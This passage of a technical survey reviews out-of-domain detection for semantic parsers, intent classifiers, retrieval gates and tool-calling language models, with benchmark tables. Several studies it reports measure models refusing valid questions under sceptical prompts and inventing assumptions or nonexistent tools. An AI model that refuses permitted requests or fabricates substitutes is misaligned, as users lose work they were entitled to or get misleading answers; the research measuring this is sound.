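Multiplying by the inverse of Σ gives less weight to differences in directions where in-domain sentences vary a lot. If the sentences have class labels, the detector can compute a mean for each class and one covariance matrix for the variation within classes, then use the distance to the closest class mean.

Suppose embeddings have only two numbers and the system covers two topics. The training sentences for one topic lie at (3, 0), (5, 0), (4, 1) and (4, −1), and those for the other at (−3, 0), (−5, 0), (−4, 1) and (−4, −1). The overall mean is (0, 0), with a variance of 16.5 in the first direction and 0.5 in the second. Within each topic, the variance is 0.5 in both directions. Without the scaling step, three new sentences get these scores:

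| New sentence | Nearest neighbour (k = 1) | Mahalanobis, one mean | Mahalanobis, one mean per topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 0), in the middle of a topic | 1 | 0.97 | 0 |
| (0, 4), far from both topics | 5 | 32 | 64 |
| (0, 0), between the topics | 3 | 0 | 32 |

The version with one mean gives its lowest score to the sentence between the topics, although no training sentence is near it. The other two methods flag that sentence. Parser training data rarely has topic labels, but each sentence is paired with a program, so a builder could use the program's main relation as the label.

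Nearest-neighbour search has to store every training sentence, and a simple implementation compares each new input with all of them. The Mahalanobis method needs only the means and a 768 × 768 matrix, however large the training set is. But it has to invert the matrix, which is impossible with fewer training sentences than dimensions, so a small project would have to reduce the dimensions or adjust the matrix first.

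### Choosing the encoder

In *Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection*, Podolskiy, Lipin and colleagues (2021) tested the version of Mahalanobis distance with one mean per class on CLINC150, Larson and colleagues' dataset of assistant requests. They fine-tuned RoBERTa to recognise the dataset's 150 supported intents and used the resulting model's embeddings. The distance score had an AUROC of 0.984, compared with 0.971 for the same model's confidence in its chosen intent. With thresholds set to catch 95% of unsupported requests, the distance score would wrongly refuse 6.8% of supported requests, and the confidence score 11.6%.

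The detector made some of its remaining mistakes on near-domain inputs. For instance, it accepted "read my friend's text message" because the assistant had an intent for sending text messages. Other apparent mistakes were due to wrong labels in the dataset, where a request for today's weather forecast was marked as unsupported even though weather was one of the intents.

Fine-tuning can make detection better or worse. When Uppaal and colleagues used newsgroup posts as in-domain text and passages from a reasoning dataset as out-of-domain text, their best fine-tuned model accepted 24.8% of the passages at a threshold that accepted 95% of the posts, while the original RoBERTa accepted none. Their explanation is that fine-tuning splits the single in-domain cluster into one cluster per class, and unfamiliar texts fall between these clusters. But in their test with news articles, where only the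 categories differed, fine-tuning raised the AUROC for Mahalanobis distance from barely better than chance to 0.877, and that for nearest neighbours to 0.925. A builder who expects both household commands and near-domain questions therefore has reason to compute distances with both the original and the fine-tuned model.

Bacciu and colleagues tested no distance detector, so it remains open whether one would have caught more runnable commands than their own network did.

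### Eight parsers with a missing relation

Ferguson and colleagues ran the first experiment on near-domain inputs to a semantic parser. They withheld relations from OVERNIGHT, a dataset of crowd-written questions and their programs in eight small domains. They then trained the SEMPRE parser and several detectors on the questions that did not need a withheld relation.

Their own detector represents a sentence by a weighted average of its word vectors, in which unexpected words count for more. It works as follows:

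1. Look up a general-purpose vector vᵢ for each word, and convert it to a domain-specific vector v̂ᵢ with a mapping learned from the in-domain questions.
2. Add up the domain-specific vectors of the surrounding words. The sum, v̄ᵢ, stands for the kind of word one would expect in that position.
3. Give the word the weight `wᵢ = 1 − cos(v̄ᵢ, v̂ᵢ)`. The cosine is 1 if the two vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.
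4. Represent the sentence as `S = Σ wᵢvᵢ / Σ wᵢ`.
5. Compute the average cosine distance from S to its k nearest neighbours among the training questions, and refuse the input if this exceeds a threshold.

For example, the air-travel parser cannot express the request "Upgrade my flight to SFO with my miles". If the cosine were 0.9 for "flight" and 0.2 for "upgrade" (invented values), their weights would be 0.1 and 0.8, so "upgrade", the word that makes the request impossible to express, would count eight times as much as the familiar word "flight".

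The table compares this detector with the parser's confidence and with an unweighted average of word vectors. The last two columns come from a second test, in which 20% of the questions were near-domain and the correct response to these questions was an empty program.

| Domain | Withheld relation | AUROC, parser confidence | AUROC, plain average | AUROC, surprise weights | Parser accuracy, no detector | Parser accuracy, surprise weights |
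|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basketball | games played | 0.660 | 0.743 | 0.755 | 35.8% | 35.6% |
| Blocks | length | 0.738 | 0.782 | 0.827 | 29.4% | 37.1% |
| Calendar | start time | 0.697 | 0.662 | 0.817 | 61.7% | 67.9% |
| Housing | size | 0.648 | 0.910 | 0.933 | 46.1% | 57.0% |
| Publications | venue | 0.631 | 0.884 | 0.978 | 51.1% | 66.8% |
| Recipes | preparation time | 0.651 | 0.670 | 0.758 | 57.0% | 55.4% |
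| Restaurants | star rating | 0.730 | 0.911 | 0.941 | 62.6% | 76.4% |
| Social | education start, employment end | 0.573 | 0.675 | 0.545 | 35.5% | 34.5% |

Averaged over the domains, the AUROC was 0.82 with surprise weights, 0.78 with the plain average and 0.67 with confidence. Comparing sentences without weights therefore accounted for most of the gain over confidence, and the surprise weights added a little more. Reduced versions of the weights did not help. Weighting words by their rarity in the training data did worse than no weighting in six of the eight domains, and computing surprise from the general-purpose vectors did worse in all eight.

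In the social domain, the parser still supported employment start dates and education end dates. Questions about the withheld dates use nearly the same words, so no unusual word marked them as out of domain. The method instead gave high weights to odd phrasing, such as "soonest" in a question about employees' finish dates. A convolutional network trained to predict which relations a sentence needs did much better, with an AUROC of 0.813. It was also the best detector for basketball and calendars, but for recipes it scored 0.505, about chance. The experiment withheld only one set of relations per domain, so it cannot show whether these differences come from the domains or the relations.

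In the second test, a perfect detector would have raised accuracy by 20 points. Surprise weights raised it by 15.7 points for publications but lowered it by 1.6 for recipes, 1.0 for the social domain and 0.2 for basketball. Ferguson and colleagues set each threshold to refuse 3% of the questions in a development set, which allows a rough estimate of how many near-domain questions the detector caught. The parser alone answered 57.0% of the recipe test correctly, or 71% of the in-domain questions. Refusing 3% of the in-domain questions would lower accuracy by 0.8 × 0.03 × 0.71, or 1.7 points, which is about the same as the 1.6-point loss. The detector must therefore have caught almost none of the near-domain recipe questions, despite an AUROC of 0.758.

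The same calculation suggests that the detector caught about 86% of the near-domain questions on publications, 78% on restaurants, 61% on housing and 40% on blocks and calendars, but under 5% in the basketball and social domains. The calculation assumes that the detector refused 3% of the in-domain test questions and that the refused questions were as easy to parse as the rest. Refusing inputs with low parser confidence was safer but achieved little, changing accuracy by between −0.2 and +3.9 points.

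### Why a low probability is a poor warning

A language model offers another measure of how unusual a sentence is. It gives each word a probability based on the words before it, and the product of these is the likelihood of the sentence:

`p(x) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(x_T | x₁, …, x_{T−1})`

One might fine-tune a language model on in-domain questions and reject any sentence to which it assigns a low likelihood. But a sentence's likelihood is the product of its word probabilities, which shrinks with length, so short sentences tend to score higher regardless of topic. Suppose the model gives each word of a ten-word in-domain question a probability of 0.2, and each word of a five-word out-of-domain command a probability of 0.1. The question's likelihood is about 0.0000001 and the command's is 0.00001, about a hundred times higher, even though each word of the command is less probable.

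*Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) reports extreme cases of this. With newsgroup posts as in-domain text and short sentences from film reviews as out-of-domain text, the likelihood from the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 had an AUROC of 0.008, which means that in almost every pair of one in-domain and one out-of-domain text, the out-of-domain text had the higher likelihood.

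Their remedy is to divide by the likelihood from a second model. They use the base model, meaning the same model before fine-tuning:

`S(x) = p_base(x) / p_fine-tuned(x)`

A high ratio is suspicious because it means that fine-tuning on in-domain text did not make the sentence easier to predict. In the example, suppose the base model gives each word of the question a probability of 0.05 and each word of the command 0.12. The ratio is then (0.05/0.2)¹⁰, about 0.000001, for the question and (0.12/0.1)⁵, about 2.5, for the command, so the command now correctly gets the higher ratio. In theory, the ratio between the true distributions of out-of-domain and in-domain text would be the best possible test if both were known. The base model stands in for the unknown out-of-domain distribution, on the assumption that users will at least type ordinary language.

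The idea predates large language models. *Likelihood Ratios and Generative Classifiers for Unsupervised Out-of-Domain Detection* (2019) applied it to assistant requests, using a small second model trained on scrambled input in place of a base model. On CLINC150, Zhang and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.883 with that method, 0.917 with the ratio between the two Llama models, and 0.821 with likelihood alone. On the newsgroup test, the ratio raised the AUROC from 0.008 to 1.000.

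Labels still help when there are many classes. The Mahalanobis method of Podolskiy and colleagues, which uses the intent labels, scored 0.982 on the same version of CLINC150.

The ratio is weaker on inputs that break the assumption about ordinary language. Spam text messages often contain misspellings meant to get past filters, and the base model predicts these as poorly as the fine-tuned one does. The ratio had an AUROC of 0.866 on such messages, while likelihood alone reached 0.960. A question-answering system that receives garbled or heavily misspelled input might have the same problem.

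### The ratio on out-of-domain questions

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the ratio could identify questions outside a question-answering model's specialty. They used three models fine-tuned from Llama 2 for mathematics, law and medicine. The in-domain questions came from standard tests in each field. The out-of-domain questions came from SQuAD (reading comprehension), BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) and PIQA (everyday physical tasks).

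Questions are short and give the detector little information, so the fine-tuned model first writes an answer. A model tends to answer in the style of its specialty even when that makes no sense. When asked whether the United States has nuclear power plants, a model fine-tuned on mathematics calculated a percentage of the fifty states and answered 30.

A question q and a generated answer a give four possible likelihood ratios: for q, for a alone, for q and a together, and for a given q. The ratio for a given q is the ratio for both together divided by the ratio for q. The table shows the AUROC of each for the seven-billion-parameter models.

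| Specialty | Out-of-domain set | Question | Answer | Both | Answer given question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | SQuAD | 0.21 | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| | BoolQ | 0.13 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| | PIQA | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Law | SQuAD | 0.25 | 0.91 | 0.20 | 0.39 |
| | BoolQ | 0.39 | 0.89 | 0.27 | 0.13 |
| | PIQA | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.00 |
| Medicine | SQuAD | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.58 |
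| | BoolQ | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.35 |
| | PIQA | 1.00 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.25 |

In Zhang and colleagues' results, the ratio for the answer is the best only for law, although they recommend it as consistently the best. The ratio for the answer given the question worked better for mathematics, and the ratio for the question alone worked better for medicine. The answer ratio is the safest choice because it is the only one that never falls far below 0.5, but for mathematics it separated reading-comprehension questions only slightly better than chance.

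Some of the low figures would be excellent if the rule were reversed. The answer-given-question ratio ranked nearly every pair of law and PIQA questions in the wrong order, so refusing questions with low scores instead of high ones would have separated the two sets almost perfectly. But someone building a zero-shot detector has no out-of-domain questions to learn the right direction from.

The method requires the weights of both models and a forward pass through each. Three of the four ratios also require an answer, so the system has to generate one before computing them. Zhang and colleagues did not test models that write programs. A base model would probably assign a low probability to almost any program in a company's private language, so the ratio for the answer might depend more on the language than on the request.

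### Dialogue systems with few or no labels

Builders of dialogue systems often lack both intent labels and out-of-domain examples. *Unsupervised Out-of-Domain Detection via Pre-trained Transformers* (2021) handles this case with a detector whose features are Mahalanobis distances from unlabelled in-domain text.

Jin, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Zero and Few-shot Knowledge-seeking Turn Detection in Task-orientated Dialogue Systems*, built a similar detector, REDE, for assistants that book hotels and restaurants through a fixed set of functions. REDE is meant to spot questions that these functions cannot answer, such as whether a hotel has a gym. It adapts a small sentence encoder to the supported requests by training it to fill in hidden words, then fits a Gaussian distribution to the requests' embeddings and flags any input in a region of low density. The log density of a single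 Gaussian is a constant minus half the Mahalanobis score, so REDE is in effect the one-mean detector described above.

REDE detected unsupported questions with an F1 of 86.0% without having trained on any. An older density method scored 73.8%, and flagging every input would have scored 64.3%. But Jin and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the best F1 on a development set containing 2,673 unsupported questions, so the result is only loosely zero-shot.

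Using five unsupported examples to rescale the embeddings raised REDE's F1 to 90.6%. An ordinary classifier trained on the same five examples and all the supported requests scored 5.7%. Even classifiers trained with 19,184 unsupported examples generalised less well than REDE. On questions that Jin and colleagues adapted from a travel forum, REDE scored 90.4%, compared with 80.8% for the best system from a public competition. REDE's density estimator scored all 4,181 test inputs in 0.07 seconds. The hardest inputs for REDE are again near-domain, such as a question about the price of parking when the system can only check whether parking is free.

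Tan, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Out-of-Domain Detection for Low-Resource Text Classification Tasks*, worked on chatbots whose builders supply perhaps fewer than 20 examples per intent. Their detector represents each intent by a prototype, the average embedding of its examples, and rejects inputs that are not similar enough to any prototype. They train the encoder that produces the embeddings on tasks from other chatbots, repeatedly picking one task and treating a sentence from another as out-of-domain. Training moves that sentence away from all the picked task's prototypes and moves an in-domain example towards the prototype of its own intent. A new chatbot then needs only its few labelled examples and no further training.

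Tan and colleagues report the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the share of out-of-domain inputs accepted equals the share of in-domain inputs refused. On Amazon reviews, simulated out-of-domain examples reduced it from 46.5% to 24.0%, but the out-of-domain test inputs were reviews of other kinds of product, much like the simulated ones. On real chatbot requests, where people had labelled the out-of-domain inputs, it fell only from 26.9% to 24.1%. A chatbot using that threshold would refuse about a quarter of valid requests. In *ProtoInfoMax*, Ni'mah, Fang and colleagues (2021) later changed the training objective and reported improvements of up to 20%.

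### Gates for retrieval systems

Distance methods have more recently been used in retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system retrieves passages relevant to a query and a language model writes an answer from them. If the collection holds nothing relevant, the system still retrieves the closest passages, and the model usually answers anyway. A detector can compare the query with the collection before retrieval and reject it if it is too far away. This adds little computation because retrieval already requires an embedding of the query.

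Triantafyllopoulos, Qu and colleagues (2025) built such a gate in *Knowing When Not to Answer*. They find the directions in which the embeddings of a collection's documents vary most and describe each query by its position along a few of them. One version of the gate takes a majority vote among the training queries inside a ball around the new query, and refuses the query if the ball is empty. The method is supervised, because the training queries include out-of-domain ones. But two of the baselines are the standard distance methods, which learn only from in-domain queries. The table gives the accuracy of each when half the queries came from other domains.

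| Detector | Learns from out-of-domain queries | COVID-19 vaccines | Substance use | StackExchange | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | no | 0.990 | 0.800 | 0.945 | 0.921 |
| Nearest neighbour | no | 0.976 | 0.976 | 0.958 | 0.935 |
| Ball, about 13 dimensions | yes | 0.985 | 0.944 | 0.913 | 0.876 |
| Support vector machine, about 136 dimensions | yes | 0.976 | 0.976 | 0.963 | 0.935 |

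The out-of-domain examples added almost nothing here, since nearest neighbours did as well without them as the support vector machine did with them. These cases were easy, though, because the two classes covered entirely different topics.

A harder test used 201 messages from an attack on a vaccine chatbot by users of the forum 4chan. Some were real vaccine questions, and Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues labelled each message by hand according to whether the collection could answer it. No detector exceeded an accuracy of 0.771. Three scored exactly 0.766, or 154 out of 201, so they probably refused all the messages, 154 of which the collection could not answer. The paper also says that most attack queries fell outside the gate's boundaries, which supports this reading.

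Another test compared a gate trained on vaccine questions and on attacks written by a language model with GPT-4o, which was prompted to judge whether each query was in domain. The test set had 150 reworded vaccine questions and 150 out-of-domain messages from the forum.

| | Out-of-domain messages refused | Vaccine questions falsely refused | Time per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate | 48 of 150 | 16 of 150 | 26 microseconds |
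| GPT-4o | 89 of 150 | 24 of 150 | 3.2 seconds |

The time reported for the gate excludes computing the embedding. The overall accuracy of the gate and GPT-4o differed clearly, at 61% against 72%, although Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues describe it as comparable. The gate also let through two-thirds of the messages it should have stopped. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so the comparison is weak evidence of how a current model would do. The gate's speed advantage is more likely to last, and it would let a system run the gate on every query and use the language model only for doubtful ones.

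The missed messages did less harm than one would expect from their number. Human raters rated the relevance of the answers to them at 4.54 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.04 for answers to messages that the gate would have refused. A language model can often give a sensible answer about a topic that its documents barely cover, but a semantic parser cannot.

A detector could screen inputs before they reach the parser by comparing them with the parser's training questions or with written descriptions of its relations. If the parser answers encyclopaedia questions, household commands should be far from this text. But "What is the crime rate of France?" would be close to "What is the population of France?" even if the ontology has no relation for crime, so the detector might accept a question that the parser can't answer.

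## Asking a language model whether the system can handle the input

A parser with no relation for crime rates cannot handle "What is the crime rate of France?" Comparing sentences may not reveal this gap, but checking a list of the parser's relations would. A general-purpose language model can make this check if its prompt includes the list. The builder describes the task, supplies the ontology or schema, and asks the model to return either a program or an empty value. This requires no training or out-of-domain examples. Unlike a probe on hidden states, it also works with models available only through a provider's interface.

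The wording of the prompt matters a great deal. Lin and colleagues tested 16 models on database questions, half of which had a planted flaw. Changing a few sentences of the prompt raised the share of flaws that the models recognised from 32% to 93%, but lowered the share of valid questions for which they wrote a query from 99% to 52%.

### A sample prompt

Suppose a factual question-answering system has only four relations. A prompt for it might read:

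```
The system answers factual questions about people and places.
It cannot change its data or control devices.

Relations:
  capital (country, city)
  population (place, number)
  place of birth (person, place)
  located in (place, place)

The input may be outside the system's task, or may need a
relation that is not in the list. Many inputs are valid.

Return JSON with these fields:
  "in_task": true or false
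  "missing": anything the input needs that no relation expresses
  "program": a SPARQL query, or null

Do not replace a missing relation with a similar one.
If in_task is false or anything is missing, set program to null.

Input: {the user's sentence}
```

For "Switch on the lights in Paris", the model should set `in_task` to false and `program` to null. For the question about crime, it should set `in_task` to true, list the crime rate as missing and set `program` to null.

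- The task description covers cases that the relations cannot settle, such as the statement "Paris is the capital of France."
- The list of relations lets the model check whether a program is possible. For an ontology as large as Wikidata's, a builder would have to retrieve the most relevant relations first. If this step misses the relation a question needs, the model may refuse a valid question.
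- The warning invites the model to check the input without asserting that anything is wrong with it.
- The `missing` field makes the model name the gap, which the system can then report to the user.
- The null program gives the model a way to refuse, like the "insufficient evidence" value in Usman's tests.
- The ban on similar relations is aimed at the most common failure that Lin and colleagues found.

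The model gives its verdict before writing the program because a program it had already written might bias the verdict. This order is only a precaution. Lin and colleagues put the SQL first and did not compare the two orders.

### The effect of a warning

Lin and colleagues started from 1,800 questions in Spider and BIRD, two public text-to-SQL benchmarks. For eight of their nine types of flaw, a language model rewrote questions to introduce exactly one flaw. A second model and human reviewers then rejected most of these rewrites. For the remaining type, the researchers kept the question and withheld part of the schema. The benchmark has 200 flawed questions of each type and pairs each with its original, so refusing every question doesn't improve a model's overall score.

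Every model received all 3,600 questions under three prompts:

- The plain prompt gives the schema and the question and asks for SQL.
- The warning prompt adds: "The question may contain errors. You must assess its validity before answering."
- The assertion prompt states that the question "is logically flawed and contains incorrect premises", which is false for the originals.

All three prompts let the model return null instead of SQL, and all three ask it for a reason. The last two also ask whether the question is valid. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the responses to flawed questions, and their grades agreed closely with those of two people on a sample of 2,160. The table gives the averages over the 16 models.

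| | Plain | Warning | Assertion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws recognised | 31.9% | 67.2% | 93.1% |
| Flaws recognised and correctly explained | 31.1% | 61.9% | 79.0% |
| Abstention score on flawed questions | 17.7% | 63.5% | 93.6% |
| Valid questions for which the model wrote SQL | 98.8% | 90.3% | 52.3% |
| Valid questions that the model called valid | not asked | 82.6% | 32.1% |

The abstention score gives half credit for a partial refusal. Under the plain prompt, the score is well below the share of flaws recognised, because models often described the problem in the reason field and wrote a query anyway. An application that reads only the SQL would miss those descriptions. Allowing a null output isn't enough to make models abstain reliably, since the plain prompt allowed one too and its scores were still low.

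SQL output for valid questions may have dropped partly because the assertion prompt leaves out the instruction to generate SQL and asks the model to explain the problem instead. This cannot account for the whole drop, because the share of valid questions that the models called valid fell just as sharply.

The averages conceal large differences between models:

| Model | Plain: flaws recognised | Warning: flaws recognised | Warning: SQL for valid questions | Assertion: flaws recognised | Assertion: SQL for valid questions |
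|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 49.2% | 67.3% | 96.9% | 85.3% | 78.8% |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 41.7% | 71.7% | 95.5% | 93.2% | 35.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 42.2% | 89.8% | 45.5% | 97.8% | 14.9% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 31.5% | 72.3% | 73.7% | 96.8% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 27.2% | 70.6% | 99.5% | 92.3% | 94.1% |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 14.7% | 58.6% | 98.7% | 96.0% | 97.4% |

Newer models recognised more flaws when the prompt gave no warning. Under this plain prompt, Claude Opus 4.6 recognised 28.1% and Opus 5.5 recognised 49.2%, while GPT-5.4 recognised 26.1% and GPT-6.1-Sol recognised 41.7%. With the warning, the two GPT models were almost level, at 70.2% and 71.7%.

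Under the assertion prompt, LLaMA 4 Maverick called only 36.3% of the valid questions valid but wrote SQL for 97.4% of them. Its abstention score on the flawed questions was 93.8%. Whether it wrote a query therefore separated the two groups much better than its stated verdict did. Whether Gemini wrote a query also separated them well. The comparison is slightly uneven, because the graders knew that every question they saw was flawed, while any SQL counted for the valid questions. Both the verdict and the null program are still worth testing as detectors, since the better one depends on the model.

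Half the questions in the benchmark are flawed, which favours prompts that encourage the model to look for flaws. If only 2% of the questions were flawed, about 74% of Gemini's refusals would be right under the warning prompt, but only 24% under the assertion prompt. For the average model, only about 12% of refusals would be right, even under the warning prompt.

The prompts did little to reduce parser errors. On the 1,726 original questions for which Lin and colleagues had a reliable reference answer, 72% of the queries returned the right result under the plain and warning prompts, and 76% under the assertion prompt. So the models that refused valid questions would have answered most of them correctly.

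### Which flaws the models recognised

Lin and colleagues broke down the results for the warning prompt by type of flaw:

| Type of flaw | Example | Recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction within the question | A film released both in 1945 and after 2000 | 97.2% |
| Contradiction with the schema | An actor's email address, when no column holds one | 92.3% |
| Beyond SQL | Which genres a director will improve in over five years | 90.0% |
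| Needs outside knowledge | Oscar nominations, when the database has none | 86.1% |
| Undefined concept | A user's "impactful reviews" | 75.7% |
| Missing condition | Prices on "that day", with no date given | 61.1% |
| Missing part of the schema | A character's powers, after removal of the link to them | 58.6% |
| Ambiguity | The product with the "highest sales" | 24.2% |
| Unclear intent | "What is the situation with their followers?" | 19.3% |

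The two hardest types have little to do with out-of-domain detection. A question about the highest sales, for example, is ambiguous but in domain, and many users would accept either revenue or units sold. The four types for which no program can work are questions that contradict the schema, ask for something SQL cannot do, need outside knowledge, or need parts of the schema that are missing. The models recognised an average of 82% of the questions in these four types.

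Two of these types are ontology gaps, but the models recognised them at very different rates. They recognised 92.3% of the gaps created by rewriting a question to ask for something the database lacked, such as an email address, and 58.6% of those created by removing part of the schema and leaving the question unchanged. A rewritten question probably asks for something conspicuously absent, whereas a schema missing a few elements still has related tables from which a model can piece together a query. The models may also have learned the complete schemas in training, since both source benchmarks are public. The lower figure is the closer comparison for a builder who tests a system by withholding symbols, as Bacciu and colleagues did.

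### Inventing an assumption

Lin and colleagues analysed 8,000 model failures. In 72.6% of them, the model had added an assumption that made the question answerable.

One user asked how many "serious allergies" a patient had, but the table listed allergies without their severity. Claude Sonnet 4.6 searched the descriptions for the words "serious" and "severe". GPT-5.4 wrote that there was no severity field and then counted all the patient's allergies. ChatGLM-5.1 wrote no SQL and explained why. Another question was how many tweets people were likely to post next Wednesday. LLaMA 4 Maverick counted the tweets already posted on Wednesdays. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash wrote that historical data could not determine the answer, but returned the same count.

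Bacciu and colleagues' parser made similar substitutions, but it had no way to signal uncertainty, while these models could have returned null. A capable model can interpret the question correctly, identify what is missing and still use the nearest available substitute.

The assertion prompt reduced invented assumptions from 81% of failures to 31%. However, failures in which the models treated a few sample rows as the whole database, or reported a column as missing when it was in the schema, rose from 1.5% of the total under the plain prompt to 58% under the assertion prompt.

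The same mistake can make a model refuse a valid question. Claude Opus 5.5 was asked when Roma hosted the Olympic Games and wrote no query because none of the rows it had been given mentioned Roma. It should have written one, even though the query might have returned an empty result. Sample rows in a prompt should therefore be labeled as only samples.

Lin and colleagues included no household commands. "Switch on the lights!" is more like an overt mismatch, such as a request for a forecast, than an unclear question, so a model given a warning would probably recognise most such commands. Commands that name something in the database are riskier, because the model could turn "Switch on the lights in Paris" into a query about Paris. More direct evidence requires tests with unrelated requests.

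### Rules and examples for a cancer database

Saxer and colleagues wrote rules for when Llama 3.3 70B should answer "unanswerable question" instead of writing SQL for their cancer database, and put these rules in the prompt with the schema. They built a test of 80 unanswerable questions, ten in each of eight categories, and also measured accuracy on 99 answerable questions.

With the rules alone, the model detected 37% of the unanswerable questions. It detected between 60% and 65% in each of the categories nearest to out-of-domain inputs and ontology gaps: questions that SQL could not answer, questions about missing columns, and questions that needed outside information. Accuracy on the 99 answerable questions was about 50% with or without the rules.

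Detection rose to almost 80% when the prompt also contained examples of answerable and unanswerable questions, and was nearly perfect in those three categories. But this is no longer zero-shot, and Saxer and colleagues took the unanswerable examples from the test set, choosing those most similar to the question under test and excluding only that question. With ten questions per category, the prompt would often have contained questions closely related to the one the model had to judge.

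Another of their results is more useful to a builder without negative examples. Examples of answerable questions alone raised average detection to 49%, from the 35% baseline they give for this comparison, while unanswerable examples alone raised it to 43%. Answerable examples may show the model more clearly what the database contains. Every builder has such examples, so this improvement requires no new data. The test is small, though, and one question changes a category's detection rate by ten percentage points.

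With either set of examples, the model still detected at most half of the questions that named a missing value, such as Martian cancer tissues, and at most 30% of those that could refer to several columns. Saxer and colleagues also tried showing the model any database errors and letting it make up to three corrections. This eliminated the errors but produced more wrong results on the answerable questions.

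### Unknown intents

Researchers on dialogue systems have used a similar method for longer. Their systems assign each request to one of a list of intents, such as "transfer money" or "report a lost card", and should reject a request that matches none. Researchers can give a language model this list with an extra option for unknown requests.

Wang, He and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Known*, tried this with ChatGPT, then a GPT-3.5 model. They gave it the names of the supported intents and told it to return "unknown" for anything else. They treated half the intents in each dataset as supported and the rest as unknown. ChatGPT caught only 22% of the unknown requests on a banking dataset with 77 intents, and 37% on the more varied CLINC150. The best detectors trained on the supported requests caught 85% and 92%.

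ChatGPT's recall fell as the list of supported intents grew. It caught 73% of unknown requests with five intents in the prompt, 49% with 20 and 32% with 40. Adding five examples of each intent raised recall to 89% with five intents but made almost no difference with 40. A parser's ontology is often much longer than these lists, which suggests that early models would have done poorly with one. ChatGPT also made up labels. In one test on CLINC150, 8.5% of its outputs were neither a supported intent nor "unknown".

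Sali and Toraman (2025), in *Navigating the Unknown*, repeated the experiment with GPT-4o. They presented each intent as a tool, added one named "fallback" for unknown requests, and required the model to call one of the tools, which prevented it from inventing labels. They also tried a hybrid method, in which a small trained classifier proposes an intent and GPT-4o, given examples of that intent, accepts or rejects it.

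| Method | Banking: unknown requests caught | Banking: F1 on known intents | CLINC150: unknown requests caught | CLINC150: F1 on known intents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small classifier with a confidence threshold | 42.5% | 92.7% | 56.0% | 95.9% |
| GPT-4o, intent names only | 66.0% | 77.2% | 82.9% | 88.5% |
| GPT-4o, up to 45 examples per intent | 53.9% | 90.7% | 85.6% | 95.7% |
| Hybrid, balanced prompt | 62.7% | 93.0% | 96.8% | 95.8% |
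| Hybrid, sceptical prompt | 84.0% | 89.7% | 99.4% | 90.5% |

Given only the intent names, GPT-4o detected far more requests with unknown intents than ChatGPT had on the same two datasets with half the intents unknown, though the test samples differed. The banking requests remained difficult because they all concern the same subject. On that dataset, adding examples helped GPT-4o with the known intents but made it accept more requests with unknown ones.

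The sceptical prompt raised recall on the banking data by 21 points and lowered F1 on the known intents by only three, a much better trade-off than Lin and colleagues' assertion prompt achieved for most models. One likely reason is that GPT-4o had to compare a request with a single proposed intent instead of searching the whole list. The hybrid method also brought Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 70B close to GPT-4o's performance. Its prompts contained a few invented examples of unknown requests, however, so it is zero-shot in a slightly looser sense.

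The same division of labour would suit a semantic parser. The parser would write a program as usual, and a language model would check whether the program expresses everything in the sentence. If the question is whether Columbus died from Covid and the program mentions only a date of death, the language model has to detect that the cause of death is missing. Sali and Toraman tested only intents, so it is not known whether language models are as good at checking programs.

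To shorten the prompt, they also tried giving GPT-4o only the five intents most similar to the request. When the prompt contained only intent names, the shorter list reduced recall for unknown requests on all six datasets, by as much as eight points. When the prompt also included ten examples per intent, the shorter list increased recall on all six. A builder who retrieves only part of a large ontology might therefore include an example question for each relation.

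### Requests that no available tool fits

Many assistants now let a language model call tools, which are functions with a name, a description and a list of parameters. A tool call is a small program, and the list of tools is the ontology. A request that no tool can handle is therefore either out-of-domain or near-domain, and the model should not call any.

The Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a standard benchmark for tool use, tests this in its irrelevance category. Version 4 has two sets of such questions, one of 240 and one of 884, according to *bfcl v4* in the documentation for the EvalScope evaluation toolkit. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (Zeng, You and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this kind on models including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview. The leading models correctly made no call in 80.2% of cases on average, and the open-weight models in 62.5%. An answer counted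 as correct whether the model explained the problem or simply replied in text, so the scores do not measure how often models admitted that they could not help.

*When2Call* (Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara, 2025) makes the task harder. It distinguishes between a model calling a tool, asking for missing details, admitting that it can't answer and making up an answer. A language model also wrote requests for the test that are closely related to the available tool but that the tool can't fulfil, such as a request for students' grades when the tool retrieves only student records. GPT-4o scored 83.8% on BFCL's irrelevance questions but chose the right behaviour only 61.3% of the time on *When2Call*, which also includes requests that a tool can serve. When GPT-4o had no tools, it invented one for 26% of the questions.

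Training on examples of refusal helped, but could reduce accuracy on requests the model should handle. Ross and colleagues fine-tuned a four-billion-parameter model on their data, which raised its irrelevance score from 41.1% to 67.5% but lowered its accuracy on requests that needed a tool from 57.9% to 51.7%. Training it to prefer the right response over a wrong one worked better on both measures than fine-tuning, with scores of 77.4% and 54.0%. An eight-billion-parameter version trained the same way lost no accuracy on tool calls.

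Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Know Tool Irrelevance?*, suggest why related requests are so much harder. In one example, a user asks whether a Spider-Man game is on sale in the Canadian PlayStation Store, but the only available tool checks Nintendo games. The tool cannot help, but it takes a title and a region as inputs, and the request supplies both. Liu and colleagues built 5,050 cases like this and tested five open-weight models with between 4 and 14 billion parameters.

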